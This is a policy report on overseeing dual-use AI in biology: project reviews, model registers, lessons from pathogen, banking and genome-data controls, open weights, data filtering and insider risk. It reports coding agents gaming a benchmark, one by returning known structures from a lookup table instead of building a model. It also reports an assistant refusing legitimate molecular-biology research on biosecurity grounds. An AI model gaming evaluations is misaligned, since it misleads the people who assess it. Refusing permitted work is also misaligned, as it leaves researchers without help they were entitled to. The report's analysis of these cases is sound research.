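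Rules outside the United States do not fill the gap. The EU's AI Act exempts research-only models. WHO's laboratory guidance covers software and data, which the American test does not, but WHO cannot enforce it.

The draft NIH policy would affect some AI designs at the next stage. Its definition of a novel agent includes, as an example, organisms made by synthetic biology "in conjunction with artificial intelligence". If official guidance gave no containment level for such an agent, the biosafety committee could not approve the work until NIH had set one. This requirement would help to contain the organism, but would not address what someone could do with a copy of the design.

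### Why review should start before publication

Researchers and journal editors at the National Academies workshop repeatedly argued that checks should happen "upstream", before anyone submits a paper. By the time a paper is submitted, the work is complete, and authors who dislike one journal's decision can try another. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist who served on the US biosecurity advisory board during the H5N1 dispute, called the publication stage "way too late in the process". After that dispute, the American Society for Microbiology set up a committee to examine papers with dual-use concerns. The committee had asked for changes to some manuscripts but had not rejected any on biosafety or biosecurity grounds.

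The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists a May 2026 paper on upstream risk-benefit reviews of AI and biology among its *AIxBio* publications. For an AI-assisted project, a sensible time for an upstream review is before scientists connect a model to sensitive data or start generating designs. At that stage, the institution can still change the question, the data or the model without discarding months of work.

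Jim Brase told the workshop that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that works on biodefence, was extending its existing dual-use reviews to computational research. One project uses computational design to create antibodies for the armed forces. Most of the laboratory's projects combine computation with experiments, so a review of only the experiments would miss part of the work. Staff also make daily decisions about releasing data and models, often with other agencies, companies and universities.

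Brase said Livermore lacked the tools and policies to make those decisions in a systematic, consistent and defensible way. Releasing information in stages can work for a dataset, because a laboratory can publish a summary first and details later, but a biological design system is harder to divide because a person either has access to it or does not. "Once anybody gets access to it, it's out of your control," he said. Livermore's experience shows that an institution with strong biosecurity expertise considers this kind of review worth doing, but not that the reviews prevent misuse. Brase gave no figures on how many projects the reviews had changed or stopped.

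### A review in three phases

*Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks* (Hattab, 2026) adapts a three-phase institutional model to AI-assisted biology. The phases are identification, risk–benefit analysis, and iterative review and decision. The model comes from international frameworks on dual-use research, and the paper adds ten practical tips for researchers, groups and institutions. The US policy sets requirements for some steps in these phases, and institutions have to work out the others themselves.

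#### Identification

A review needs a trigger, because a committee that examined every use of AI would have no time for difficult cases. Workshop participants thought most computational biology was of low concern. The biosafety officer could therefore start with a short form to check whether a project involves a pathogen or toxin, sensitive data, a model above a certain risk level in the register, or any of the seven outcomes. Any "yes" would send the project for closer examination, but would not mean it was dangerous.

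The officer should also keep the negative answers. The federal review body may audit up to 25% of the statements that a project raises no concern, and an institution could check a smaller random sample of its own. Otherwise it could not tell whether scientists were answering "no" too readily.

The scientist then describes what the AI system will do. The description should name the deployment, the data it can reach and the kind of output it will produce. It should also say who chooses which outputs to pursue, and whether the system can send a design to a DNA supplier or a laboratory robot without a person's approval. "We will use AI to assist protein design" is too vague, because it could mean that a model checks a person's designs or that it generates thousands of its own. It also helps to ask the scientist how the team would do the work without the model. The AI probably adds little risk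 if the work would just take a week longer, but the reviewers need to look much more closely if nobody could do it.

Reviewers should then consider the capabilities and outputs of concern. Pannu and colleagues recommend assessing what an AI model can do rather than which pathogens it deals with. A list of pathogens is easy to follow but can give a false sense of security, because modern biotechnology can transfer a trait from one organism to another. Pannu and colleagues matched established categories of dual-use research with examples of AI capabilities. At the time of their publication in May 2025, scientists had fully demonstrated only one of these examples, the design of viral variants that can evade immunity. The list of examples needs regular revision, but that one is directly relevant to an influenza laboratory.

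The Center for Health Security gives priority to AI that could make it much easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories, and to AI that could help create new agents able to start a pandemic in people, animals or plants. A toxin project could still cause serious harm, but toxins don't spread from person to person, so a committee with little time has good reason to examine transmissible agents most carefully.

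#### Risk–benefit analysis

Reviewers should weigh the benefit of the risky part of a project, which may be much smaller than the benefit of the whole. A better influenza vaccine would be very valuable, but that does not justify every question a vaccine scientist might ask a model. The scientist should explain what each output would add to the vaccine and how the team would use it.

A committee can often resolve a dual-use concern by finding a safer method that would answer the same question, because it then does not have to decide exactly how dangerous the original plan was. The team might be able to use an isolated protein instead of a complete virus, a harmless relative instead of a dangerous strain, or existing measurements instead of new predictions. A narrower model or a smaller set of data might also be enough. The committee should consider what would be lost by refusing the work,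 especially if the project could help during an outbreak.

Judging the likelihood of misuse is the least exact part of a review, because nobody can reliably estimate how likely a stranger is to misuse a particular design ten years from now. The test in the July policy is whether experts would expect an outcome "with a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes remote possibilities but leaves room for disagreement. A committee should record its reasons, including any dissent, so that later reviewers know which assumptions to check.

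#### Decision, renewal and stopping

Approval normally comes with conditions. The July policy's examples include strict cybersecurity, limited access to laboratories and materials, and disclosure to a publisher before researchers submit a manuscript. For an AI-assisted project, the committee could also fix the model version, forbid fine-tuning, limit the number and type of designs, and require a person to approve each DNA order. It should decide in advance what scientists must do with any hazardous output they did not ask for. Some participants at the National Academies workshop favoured starting with limited access to results and widening it as reviewers learn more. This is safer than starting with wide access and restricting it later, because nobody can withdraw information once it is public.

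The July policy requires institutions to re-evaluate the mitigation plans of approved projects at least once a year. The draft NIH policy would let a biosafety approval last up to three years, but scientists would need approval before making any change that might affect the original assessment. Hosts release new models much more often than that, so the dual-use approval should lapse when the deployment's register entry does, and a significant change to that entry should reopen the approval.

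Under the July policy, a scientist whose federally funded work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. An institution that fails to recognise and report such work can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. Researchers need instructions for stopping a computational project because the steps are less obvious than for a laboratory experiment. The team should cancel running jobs, suspend automated agents, preserve the log and avoid circulating the outputs. Deleting everything would prevent anyone from finding out what the model had produced and who had seen it.

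### Which change reopens the vaccine project's review

The vaccine laboratory's original review covers only the protein-stability project, and changes to that project call for different responses.

| Change | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The host redesigns the login page | None | The deployment can do nothing new |
| The team moves to a closely related seasonal strain | The biosafety officer amends the approval | The purpose and likely outputs are the same |
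| The host releases a version that can handle more kinds of virus | Access stops until the committee has assessed the new version | The original review assessed a narrower model |
| A scientist wants the model to explore how a protein change affects the infection of cells | The committee reopens the dual-use review before any further requests | The project would study a new property of the virus |
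| The team wants to connect the model to the notes on influenza variants | The committee reopens the review before making the connection | The model could combine sequences with experimental results |
| The team plans to put a design into a live virus | The committee carries out a full review, and the team checks whether federal review applies | A computational design would become a biological agent |

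The question about infecting cells is the most likely to be missed, because it needs no new software, data or equipment. It could lead towards a change in the hosts or tissues the virus infects, which is one of the seven outcomes. Federal rules would not stop the scientist from asking the model, but the laboratory should reopen its review at that point, since the answer could be sensitive even if nobody makes the virus.

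The plan to use a live virus also matters because the federal list of outcomes includes "stability", and the purpose of this project is to make a protein more stable. An isolated protein that cannot cause disease appears to fall outside the policy's definition of a biological agent. But if the team put the same change into a virus that can reproduce, for instance to make a live vaccine, it might make the virus itself more stable. The work would count as potential dangerous gain-of-function research only if it could also have serious consequences for society. A weakened vaccine strain might well not meet that condition, but the team could no longer treat the project as ordinary protein design.

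To review the question about infecting cells, the committee would need the following from the register:

- the model's version, and whether the host has changed its safeguards since the last review
- the data and tools connected to it
- the names of the approved users and the written purpose
- the reasons for the deployment's risk level.

The committee would need the log entry for the request in which the new question first appeared, the requests just before and after it, the model's answers, and any documents retrieved or sequences sent to outside servers. It should also see earlier flags and how the biosafety officer resolved them. The committee could then tell whether the scientist stopped when the new question arose or had already been pursuing it for weeks. It doesn't need to read every prompt from all six scientists. The officer could prepare an extract that describes hazardous outputs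 in general terms, and let reviewers open the originals in a secure room if the description is not enough.

The records would not include work done on a private account, and the laboratory would have to request the model's ability tests from the host. The committee would also need to speak to the scientist, who may have a good explanation that is not in the log.

A biosafety committee could run the review, but it would have to keep some of its records out of public view. The draft NIH policy would require institutions to post the committee's minutes online for at least five years, with permitted redactions. Public minutes are good for accountability, but they should not include a detailed account of how a model might improve a virus. The laboratory could publish the decision and its general reasons, and keep the technical assessment in a restricted file.

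### Expertise, foresight and private funding

Many committees lack the expertise to judge an AI system. The draft NIH policy would require biosafety committees to include specialists for some kinds of work, such as experts in animal containment, but it does not mention AI expertise. The July policy calls for life scientists on institutional review entities. The required fields for the government-wide review body include cybersecurity but not AI, although the body may add others. Biologists can also lack biosecurity knowledge. Imperiale told the workshop that, like most biologists, he had not heard of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, until he joined the advisory board.

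Institutions can partly solve this problem. A committee needs someone who can explain what the model can do and test that explanation, but it doesn't have to understand how the model's weights produce an answer. The draft NIH policy allows committees to use outside consultants, and several small institutions could share one. The host's staff may know the model best, but they have a commercial interest in its use and should not be the only advisers. Imperiale also recommended "red teaming", in which people look for ways to misuse the research. This will be harder for small institutions than for Livermore, which found its tools inadequate even with its own computing specialists.

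A second objection is that reviewers cannot foresee what a model will produce. This is true, and it is more serious for AI than for ordinary experiments because a model can generate thousands of designs between two monthly meetings. The committee can approve a range of acceptable outputs instead of predicting each one. The vaccine team might first run the model on a harmless protein, show the results to the biosafety officer, and then produce a limited set of influenza designs. Screening software and stopping rules could catch some unexpected outputs, but they would not prevent the model from producing a hazardous design, so the review also has to limit who can see the outputs.

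New technology can also change the risk of old results. Feilim Mac Gabhann of Johns Hopkins, who spoke for one of the workshop's discussion groups, warned that information considered low-risk at release may become high-risk later. A design that no laboratory can make today might be easy to make in five years. Reviewers can set conditions for reassessing stored data, but they cannot recall published results.

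Coverage is the hardest problem for an institution to solve alone, because the federal rules depend on public funding. An institution that receives federal life-science money must assess all its life-science research against the policy's definitions and report any privately funded dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function work every year. A company with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, though not doing so may affect its later eligibility for federal grants and contracts. The policy acknowledges that stopping all such research would require new legislation, and it leaves options for privately funded work to a group of agencies.

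The same gap exists in the rules for buying synthetic DNA. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new screening system as workable for federally funded science and urges Congress to extend it to everyone else. For now, if the vaccine laboratory belonged to a company with no federal funding, its best protection would be its own review and any contract conditions set by its AI hosts, investors or customers.

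## Evidence from pathogen, banking and genome-data controls

No published study appears to have measured whether any of the five controls prevents misuse of biological AI. There is also little evidence on ordinary computer security in laboratories. A 2026 scoping review of laboratory cyberbiosecurity, the protection of a laboratory's data, software and networked equipment, included 30 articles, only two of which were implementation studies. Advice on restricting the vaccine laboratory's database or protecting its logs is therefore based mostly on reasoning about threats rather than on the experience of laboratories that have followed it.

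Older regimes have used similar controls for years on dangerous pathogens, bank accounts and human genomes, and some of them publish results.

### The Federal Select Agent Program

Since 2003, American organisations have had to register with the Federal Select Agent Program before possessing, using or transferring any pathogen or toxin on an official list. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) run the program together. Its rules apply to private companies as well as laboratories with federal grants. Avian influenza virus is on the list, so the vaccine laboratory might already be registered.

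An application describes the agents, the people with access, the rooms and the work. Inspectors visit before the program issues a certificate, and return later with or without warning. The FBI checks each person's records every three years. The organisation must keep an inventory, renew its registration at least every three years, and have it amended before changing the agents, the rooms or the work.

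The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024 gives these results:

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered organisations at the end of the year | 230 |
| People approved for access at the end of the year | 8,902 |
| People barred after a records check | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Reported thefts | 0 |
| Reported losses | 9 |
| Reported releases | 273 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |

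A "release" includes any exposure of a worker, such as a needlestick, and none of the 273 releases made anyone ill. The program also reports that work in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers since 2003 and no illness among the public. Without a comparable group of unregulated laboratories, it is unclear how much of this good record is due to the rules.

Unregistered laboratories reported 190 of the releases and accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment afterwards. Many were clinical or diagnostic laboratories, which can receive a dangerous agent in a patient's sample before anyone has identified it. These figures show that many exposures happen outside the register. They cannot be used to judge whether registered or unregistered laboratories were more careful, because the report does not give the number of samples each group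 handled.

Eight of the nine losses were record-keeping problems, including some where staff had used or destroyed material without updating the inventory. In the ninth case, the laboratory recovered the material. The program had to notify the FBI each time, so poor records created work for investigators even when nothing dangerous was missing. A model register would probably produce similar false alarms, such as when a group stopped using a deployment and nobody closed the entry.

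The records check barred 18 people in a year when the program granted 4,210 approvals. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious criminal convictions and three were unlawful drug users. These are legal grounds for exclusion that the FBI can look up, so a scientist with a clean record who intended harm would pass the check.

Registered organisations change their work often. In 2024, the program approved 960 amendments that needed its review, about four per organisation. Of these, 551 modified an existing description of work and 126 added a new one. If the laboratories had updated their registrations only at renewal, many entries would have been wrong for much of the three-year registration period. A model register updated only at renewal would probably have the same problem.

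#### Enforcement

*Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) examines the program as a possible model for AI regulation. The paper reports that the program had suspended or revoked about 10 registrations by 2016, when about 300 organisations were registered, and takes this as evidence that risky behaviour would otherwise have continued. The program had also prevented about 10 potentially hazardous experiments by late 2021, under rules that require advance approval for a few kinds of work. In 2024 it received two requests for such experiments, both to produce versions of botulinum toxin, and approved them.

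These cases are better evidence than the low accident figures, because in each one the program stopped something specific. They still don't show that anyone would otherwise have been harmed. Anderson-Samways and Acharya also relied on interviews with three former CDC officials, who knew the program well but were not independent of it because they had worked as its inspectors.

Inspections depend on the agency being able to operate, and in 2025 a lapse in government funding limited the Federal Select Agent Program's operations for 43 days. The program issued 164 final inspection reports that year and made two findings that needed urgent action, according to its annual summary. APHIS gives 10 urgent findings for 2024. Laboratories may have become safer, but inspectors also seem to have made fewer visits. After adjusting for reports carried over between years, the 2025 figures imply about 169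 inspections, compared with 196 in 2024.

#### Forgotten freezers and new agents

When CDC (2024) proposed changes to the rules, it disclosed that organisations had reported at least 100 discoveries of listed agents or toxins that they were not registered to hold. Many were samples from studies by people who had left, and nobody had taken them over. Some containers were labelled with obsolete pathogen names. Others had not been used since decades before the rules existed. CDC wanted the rules to state explicitly that every such discovery must be reported immediately, on a new form. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), the final rule that followed in December, updated the list of agents and left the other proposals for separate action.

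This happened under a mandatory register with inspectors and criminal penalties. An institution's voluntary register of AI systems will presumably miss more, since a downloaded model takes up no physical space and a scientist can copy it in minutes. The discoveries also suggest that nobody should leave their job at the vaccine laboratory until someone else has taken ownership of their deployments and of any model copies on their machines.

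Anderson-Samways and Acharya consider the program's fixed list its main weakness, because the list does not cover newly engineered pathogens. They prefer Canada's system, which has a list but also requires a licence and a risk assessment for potentially dangerous work with novel pathogens.

#### Costs to research

Before the expanded rules took effect, Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reported an official estimate that they would affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 in the following year. Far fewer institutions are registered now. From 2015 to 2024, 105 withdrew. All three that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents, though the paperwork could still have been part of the reason. New applicants can wait a long time, and one application approved in 2024 dated from 2019.

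Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, discusses a study by Dias and colleagues that compared research output before and after 2002. The number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose, but funding rose faster.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, not on the list | 26 | 17 |

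Output per dollar also fell for the unregulated bacterium, so something other than the rules was raising costs. If the same trend affected all three organisms, the remaining increase in cost per paper was about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. We cannot attribute all of this increase to the rules, because the study did not consider what kind of research the money funded. Morse's caution is sensible, but the anthrax result is large enough that an institution should measure what its own controls cost.

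The comparison with AI is closest for registration. It is weakest for containment, because an inspector can count vials and examine a locked room but cannot establish how many copies of a model exist. The program's experience supports a model register with named owners and compulsory amendments, but weakens the case for one that relies on a fixed list of dangerous models or pathogens.

### Suspicious-activity reports from banks

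The anti-money-laundering rules that inspired the "Know Your Scientist" proposal require banks to identify their customers, assess how risky they are, watch for unusual transactions and report suspicious ones to the authorities. In the United States, the reports go to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which received about 4.6 million in the 2023 financial year.

In 2017, 19 American banks surveyed by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade association, reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious-activity reports. At the median bank among those that kept track, 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that share held for all 19 banks, there would have been about 25,600 inquiries, or one for every 625 alerts. Europol estimated in 2017 that European authorities investigated about 10% of the reports they received.

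A report can be useful even if it never prompts a follow-up call. An investigator may find it in a database two years later while looking into someone else, and the duty to report may deter some criminals from using banks at all. These benefits are hard to count, but the figures show that most of the effort goes into examining activity that nobody pursues.

The 19 banks employed more than 14,000 people on these rules and related sanctions checks, and spent about $2.4 billion in a year. The Bank Policy Institute represents banks that want lighter rules, so it had an interest in showing a heavy burden, but the volume of reports makes a large cost believable.

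Legitimate customers also lose access. A survey published in 2018 by the US Government Accountability Office estimated that 80% of US banks near the Mexican border limited or did not offer accounts to customers considered at high risk of money laundering, because those customers drew heavier regulatory scrutiny. A bank can be punished for keeping a criminal as a customer but loses little by turning away an honest business that handles a lot of cash. An AI host would have a similar incentive to refuse virologists if regulators penalised it for every case of misuse it missed and nobody recorded the scientists it wrongly excluded.

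Misuse of biological AI is presumably much rarer than money laundering, so an even smaller share of AI alerts than of banking alerts would point to actual misuse. Scientific requests are also harder to interpret than payments. However, a biosafety officer can ask a scientist directly about a flagged request, whereas a bank generally may not tell a customer that it has filed a report.

The banking results support keeping inference logs that an investigator can search later. They weaken the case for sending every automatic flag to an outside authority, and support having someone who knows the project review each flag first.

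### Controlled access to human genomes

Genome databases offer a precedent for approving data use by purpose. Many hold detailed genetic and medical information from volunteers. Carter and Butchello cite UK Biobank, where a committee oversees applications to ensure applicants are "bona fide researchers". In the United States, a scientist who wants restricted data from NIH's main genome database describes the proposed research, and an official at the scientist's institution signs the request. An NIH committee then checks whether the research fits the volunteers' consent. This is close to an approved-use class, since permission for one project does not cover another.

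In 2008, a study showed that pooled genetic data could reveal whether a particular person had taken part in the research. NIH had published such data openly and responded by moving it behind controlled access. Anyone could have downloaded the data before then, so the change protected volunteers only from people who did not already have a copy.

Some breaches have become known because the researchers published their work. In 2009, *PNAS* retracted a paper that used NIH data still under a publication embargo. Counts of known violations are therefore a poor guide to hidden ones, and would be even less reliable for weapons work, which researchers are unlikely to publish.

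In 2019 the inspector general of the US health department found gaps in NIH's supervision of those who use its sensitive data, and recommended that NIH require security training and security plans from them. Since January 2025, NIH has required approved users of its genomic data to attest that their computer systems meet a federal security standard. These attestations are easy to collect, but they do not show that anyone has inspected the systems.

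Traditionally, approved scientists download the data to their own institution. The committee has seen their written purpose but does not see each analysis. A trusted research environment can close this gap by recording each query.

The two kinds of data also differ in whom they can harm. A genome committee can compare a proposal with what the volunteers agreed to in the consent form. Virus data come with no such form, and the people at risk from misuse never agreed to anything, so reviewers have to make a much broader judgement about benefit and harm. Genome databases provide evidence that approved-use classes can set limits that honest researchers can follow, but little evidence that declaring a purpose helps detect misuse unless someone also monitors what users do.

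### Six organisations that tried managed access

NTI's framework for biological AI tools drew on interviews with six organisations that had introduced managed access or were considering it. Carter and Butchello describe the organisations but do not name them.

| Organisation | What it holds | How it manages access | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small international organisation | A tool and data for testing DNA-order screening | Checks on identity, affiliation and reason, plus a signed agreement | Under consideration |
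| Small foundation | Datasets for training biological AI | Email request, password and individual access key | In use |
| US national laboratory | Biodefence data and design systems | Some resources public, some for vetted collaborators, and some for use only on site under supervision | Partly in use |
| International vaccine collaboration | Virus databases, models and experimental systems | Contracts with partners and vetting of future users | In development |
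| Funder and developer | Databases and large biological models | Possible hosted access for users with academic credentials | Not final; some smaller models already public |
| US national laboratory | A detailed model of epidemics in the United States | Staff run the model and brief federal agencies on the results | In use |

The interviews covered how the arrangements worked, whether they met users' needs and what had gone wrong. None of the six reported a measured effect on misuse. The interviews therefore show what organisations find practical, but provide little evidence about whether managed access prevents misuse.

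The foundation's passwords and access keys are less relevant to biosecurity than they look, because it introduced them mainly to let the scientists who supplied the data publish first. To reduce biosecurity risk, it removes sequences that match known pathogens or toxins before sharing a dataset. It has had little need to verify strangers, since most of its users so far have been people it already knew.

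Concerns about resources differed greatly with the size of the organisation. The smaller organisations worried about hosting fees, staff time and lawyers' bills for licences. The foundation said that no single licence suited all its data suppliers, and that working out a solution had taken considerable time and money. Both national laboratories already had computers, contracting staff and procedures for checking collaborators, and neither described resources as a serious problem. However, a government host may be less attractive to foreign scientists, and one interviewee feared that some would hesitate to identify themselves in case their research interests made them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

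Even the well-equipped organisations lacked a reliable way to judge risk. The biodefence laboratory consulted experts case by case because it knew of no established method. The vaccine collaboration found the assessment complicated because it had to cover accidents, deliberate misuse, data security and automated experiments together. The group with the epidemic model had an easier decision because its government sponsor told it to restrict access. The group thought it would have struggled to decide without that instruction.

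The epidemic model has the strictest arrangement, in which agencies never operate the model themselves. An agency asks about a scenario, the laboratory's staff run the model, and people who can explain the results brief the agency. The vaccine laboratory could treat its most sensitive variant notes the same way, with one trained person querying them and giving colleagues a summary.

This would be slow because the full epidemic model needs so much computing power that the laboratory can run only a limited number of scenarios. The laboratory's closed approach has also left it with few places to publish, because most journals expect authors to share their models. Several of the other organisations had to negotiate with publishers over what they could withhold.

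These cases are evidence that retrieval restrictions and controlled hosting can work, at least for organisations with staff to run them. They also weaken confidence in the risk levels a register would record, because six organisations that had thought seriously about the problem were still largely judging risk for themselves.

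## Open-weight models, insiders and unequal access

The organisations that tried managed access could set conditions because they still held the model or the data. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody has that control. Suppose a scientist in the vaccine laboratory downloads an open protein-design model onto a home computer. The register has no entry for it, nothing enforces the use classes or retrieval restrictions, and nobody keeps a log. The laboratory can search its own machines for unregistered models and forbid staff to use them on its data, but it relies on the scientist to follow that rule at home and to tell the dual-use committee about the work.

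All five controls are also poor at detecting misuse by authorized users, and they can exclude legitimate researchers who lack the backing of a well-known institution.

### How many biological models have safeguards

On 20 February 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which describes a database of 1,196 models released since about September 2024. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 95% of frontier language models but only 1.4% of the other biological models. It did not test whether the safeguards worked. It used AI to extract most of the details from research papers, and people then checked every safeguard the AI reported. The count may therefore miss safeguards the AI overlooked but should include few false ones.

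Developers had released the weights of about 23% of the models. This understates how easily people can obtain the tools, because 46% of the models came with their training data and 28% with their training code, which together can substitute for the weights. Only 3.8% were available solely through an API.

Open models also spread through fine-tuning. Researchers had made 253 of the models by fine-tuning an existing one, including 58 from ESM-2, a family of protein models. If its developer withdrew ESM-2, those 58 models and every downloaded copy of ESM-2 would still work.

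### Filtering the training data

A developer who wants to release a model's weights safely can leave dangerous material out of the training data. Every copy of the model then lacks that knowledge, whereas a user can delete a separate safety classifier. The AI Security Institute, a British government research body, notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify open release.

The institute and its academic partners tested this in October 2026. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models with the ESM-2 design from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they compared a model trained on all the data with models trained on filtered data. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8% of the entries,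 and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11%.

The models then had to fill in hidden amino acids, predict the effects of mutations, and predict which distant parts of a protein touch each other. Filtering made them worse at all three tasks on viral proteins, at least at the larger sizes, and had little effect on other proteins. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins widened as the models grew. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered model's predictions about mutations in viral proteins improved by 0.196, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the laboratory ranking. A model trained without viral proteins improved by 0.071. On other proteins, both improved by about 0.23.

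The protection was very uneven. Most of the loss on viral proteins was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. On nine sets of measurements from the family that includes influenza, the largest filtered model's score fell by only 0.018, so the filter would have given almost no protection in the vaccine laboratory's own field. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering generally reduced a model's performance most on the virus families where the unfiltered version did best. ESM-2 models are relatively weak on viral proteins, so there may have been little ability on influenza proteins for filtering to remove.

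Filtering was also cheap to reverse. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the missing proteins restored almost all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end processor and cost $47 to $79. The estimate leaves out the work of finding suitable data, although most of the relevant protein sequences are public. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might be a more serious obstacle in much larger models.

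These results come from one model design, with a single training run for each version. They measure how well a model predicts features of viral proteins, which only indirectly indicates whether it could help someone cause harm. They are still strong evidence against treating a filtered model as permanently safe. GovAI similarly describes filtering as a way to slow or deter misuse.

The study's results are more encouraging for controls on data. Removing only some virus families from the training data reduced the 650-million-parameter models' ability mainly on those families. Restricting new data on a particular family could therefore limit what models learn about it without much harm to other research. This supports the idea behind Biosecurity Data Levels, though only for data that are not already public.

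### Rebuilding a tool from its description

A developer can also withhold the weights and publish only a paper, but AI coding agents have made this less secure. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four agents could rebuild selected functions of three biological tools. Each agent had 12 hours on one graphics processor, the original training data and no internet access. It received the full paper about the tool in some attempts and only the abstract in others. The researchers then compared each rebuilt tool with the original on a single measure.

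| Tool | Result | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A closed-source tool that designs molecules | All four agents scored between 99% and 102% of the original on average, with or without the full paper | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs a sequence to fit a protein structure | The best agent averaged 109.5% with the paper and 101% with the abstract | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures | No agent clearly rebuilt it | $31.24 |

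Agents could score above 100% without building better tools, because they could concentrate on the one measure that counted. On RFdiffusion3, one agent scored highly by returning known protein structures from a lookup table instead of training a model. Muthupandiyan and colleagues also found moderate evidence that some agents remembered the published code of the two open tools. Memory explains the scores on the molecule-design tool less well, because its code is not public.

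For the simplest tool, the full paper gave the agents no advantage over the abstract, so a developer would have gained little by publishing less detail. But every agent had the original training data, so a developer who withholds its training data as well as the weights is much better protected than this experiment might suggest.

### Open release or restriction

O'Brien and colleagues point out that open weights let researchers around the world study and improve a model that most of them could never afford to build. Open weights would also let the vaccine laboratory keep its variant notes on its own servers.

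In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, Rivera (2025) argues in detail against managed access for the tools of that time. Scientists often need the weights to fine-tune a model for their own problem or connect it to other software. Closed models are also harder to check. When *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 without its code, a group of researchers complained in an open letter that even the peer reviewers had been denied access. The hosted version allowed ten submissions a day and a fixed set of small molecules, and the group said these limits prevented a proper evaluation. Scientists may also waste effort copying what they cannot use. Researchers had already recreated AlphaFold 2 as an open tool called OpenFold.

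Rivera adds that security experts had not defined which capabilities were dangerous enough to justify these burdens. Until they did, managed access would probably obstruct legitimate science more than it improved security.

Restrictions on hosted models can also lead scientists to use open-weight ones. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a small test in which Claude Opus 5.5 refused, on biosecurity grounds, to research a method of removing human DNA from patients' samples. A molecular biologist graded the answers from the models that responded. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both open-weight, got 85% at their highest settings, and the older Claude Opus 5 got 75%. A test with one question and one judge cannot establish which model is best, but it shows how easily a scientist can find an alternative when a model refuses.

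The main argument for restricting model weights is that a release cannot be undone, whereas a developer who has been too cautious can still publish the weights later. This matters most for a small group of models, such as one trained on unpublished experiments showing how changes to a dangerous virus affect its spread. Few people need such a model, and a host could give most of them access without handing over the weights. Under NTI's framework, which follows this reasoning, developers would release only the lowest-risk models in full to everyone.

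Rivera accepts that more capable tools may need restrictions in the near to medium term, so the disagreement is largely about where to set the threshold and who should bear the burden. The case for restriction is strongest when a model depends on something others cannot easily obtain, such as years of unpublished measurements, because restriction could then make a lasting difference. Restricting a model that depends on public data and a method that a coding agent can reproduce for $20 will inconvenience honest users and delay a determined person by perhaps a few days. The developer would also have to recognise the danger before release, which even experienced organisations have found difficult.

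### Approved insiders and stolen credentials

Someone with legitimate access has already passed the entry check, and someone using a stolen password appears to have. Feldman and colleagues argue that detecting gradual misuse requires monitoring, and that establishing who was responsible also requires verified identities. An institution therefore needs both, as well as limits on what any one person can do.

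| Measure | What it can catch or prevent | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | A scientist who tries to approve their own project, or an administrator who tries to change a record of their own activity | Misuse within one person's normal duties, and two people acting together |
| Access reviews | Accounts that belong to former staff, and permissions left over from finished projects | A current scientist who still has a good reason for access |
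| Inference logs | Unusual sign-ins, large transfers of data, and work outside the declared purpose | Misuse that resembles ordinary work, and anything done on another system |

In the vaccine laboratory, separation of duties would mean that a scientist who wants to connect a model to the variant notes needs the biosafety officer to approve the connection and the database manager to set it up. This also catches honest mistakes, since two other people have to understand the request. OpenAI requires its biology customers to review access periodically, but a laboratory should also review a person's access as soon as they change projects or leave.

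If an outsider signs in with an approved scientist's stolen credentials, the log will name the wrong person. An unfamiliar location or unusual hour may help an investigator notice the problem, but the scientist should have a chance to explain before anyone treats the entry as proof. A physical security key makes a stolen password much less useful, but it does not stop a colleague from using an account that someone has left open.

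Detection will sometimes fail, so it also helps to limit what each account can reach. If a scientist can open the variant notes only during a project that needs them, an insider or a thief will find less to take at other times. An AI agent that works with a scientist's permissions should likewise lose them when its task ends. There appear to be no published figures on how often insiders misuse biological AI or how many of them these measures catch.

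All of this requires staff, and a laboratory with only four may have nobody to approve the head's requests except someone who reports to the head. The laboratory could ask a larger institution to provide an independent reviewer, but a host might just as easily decide that the laboratory is too small to trust.

### Researchers without a trusted institution

Under the "Know Your Scientist" proposal, a host decides which institutions to trust. Feldman and colleagues suggest looking for a biosafety committee, a good compliance record, federally funded research under established oversight, or an existing relationship with the host. Each is a reasonable sign of supervision, but together they favour large American universities. A public-health laboratory in a poorer country could do excellent work on outbreaks and have none of the four. Even a light check can exclude people. GISAID, a major database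 of influenza sequences, requires an institutional email address, which an independent researcher may not have.

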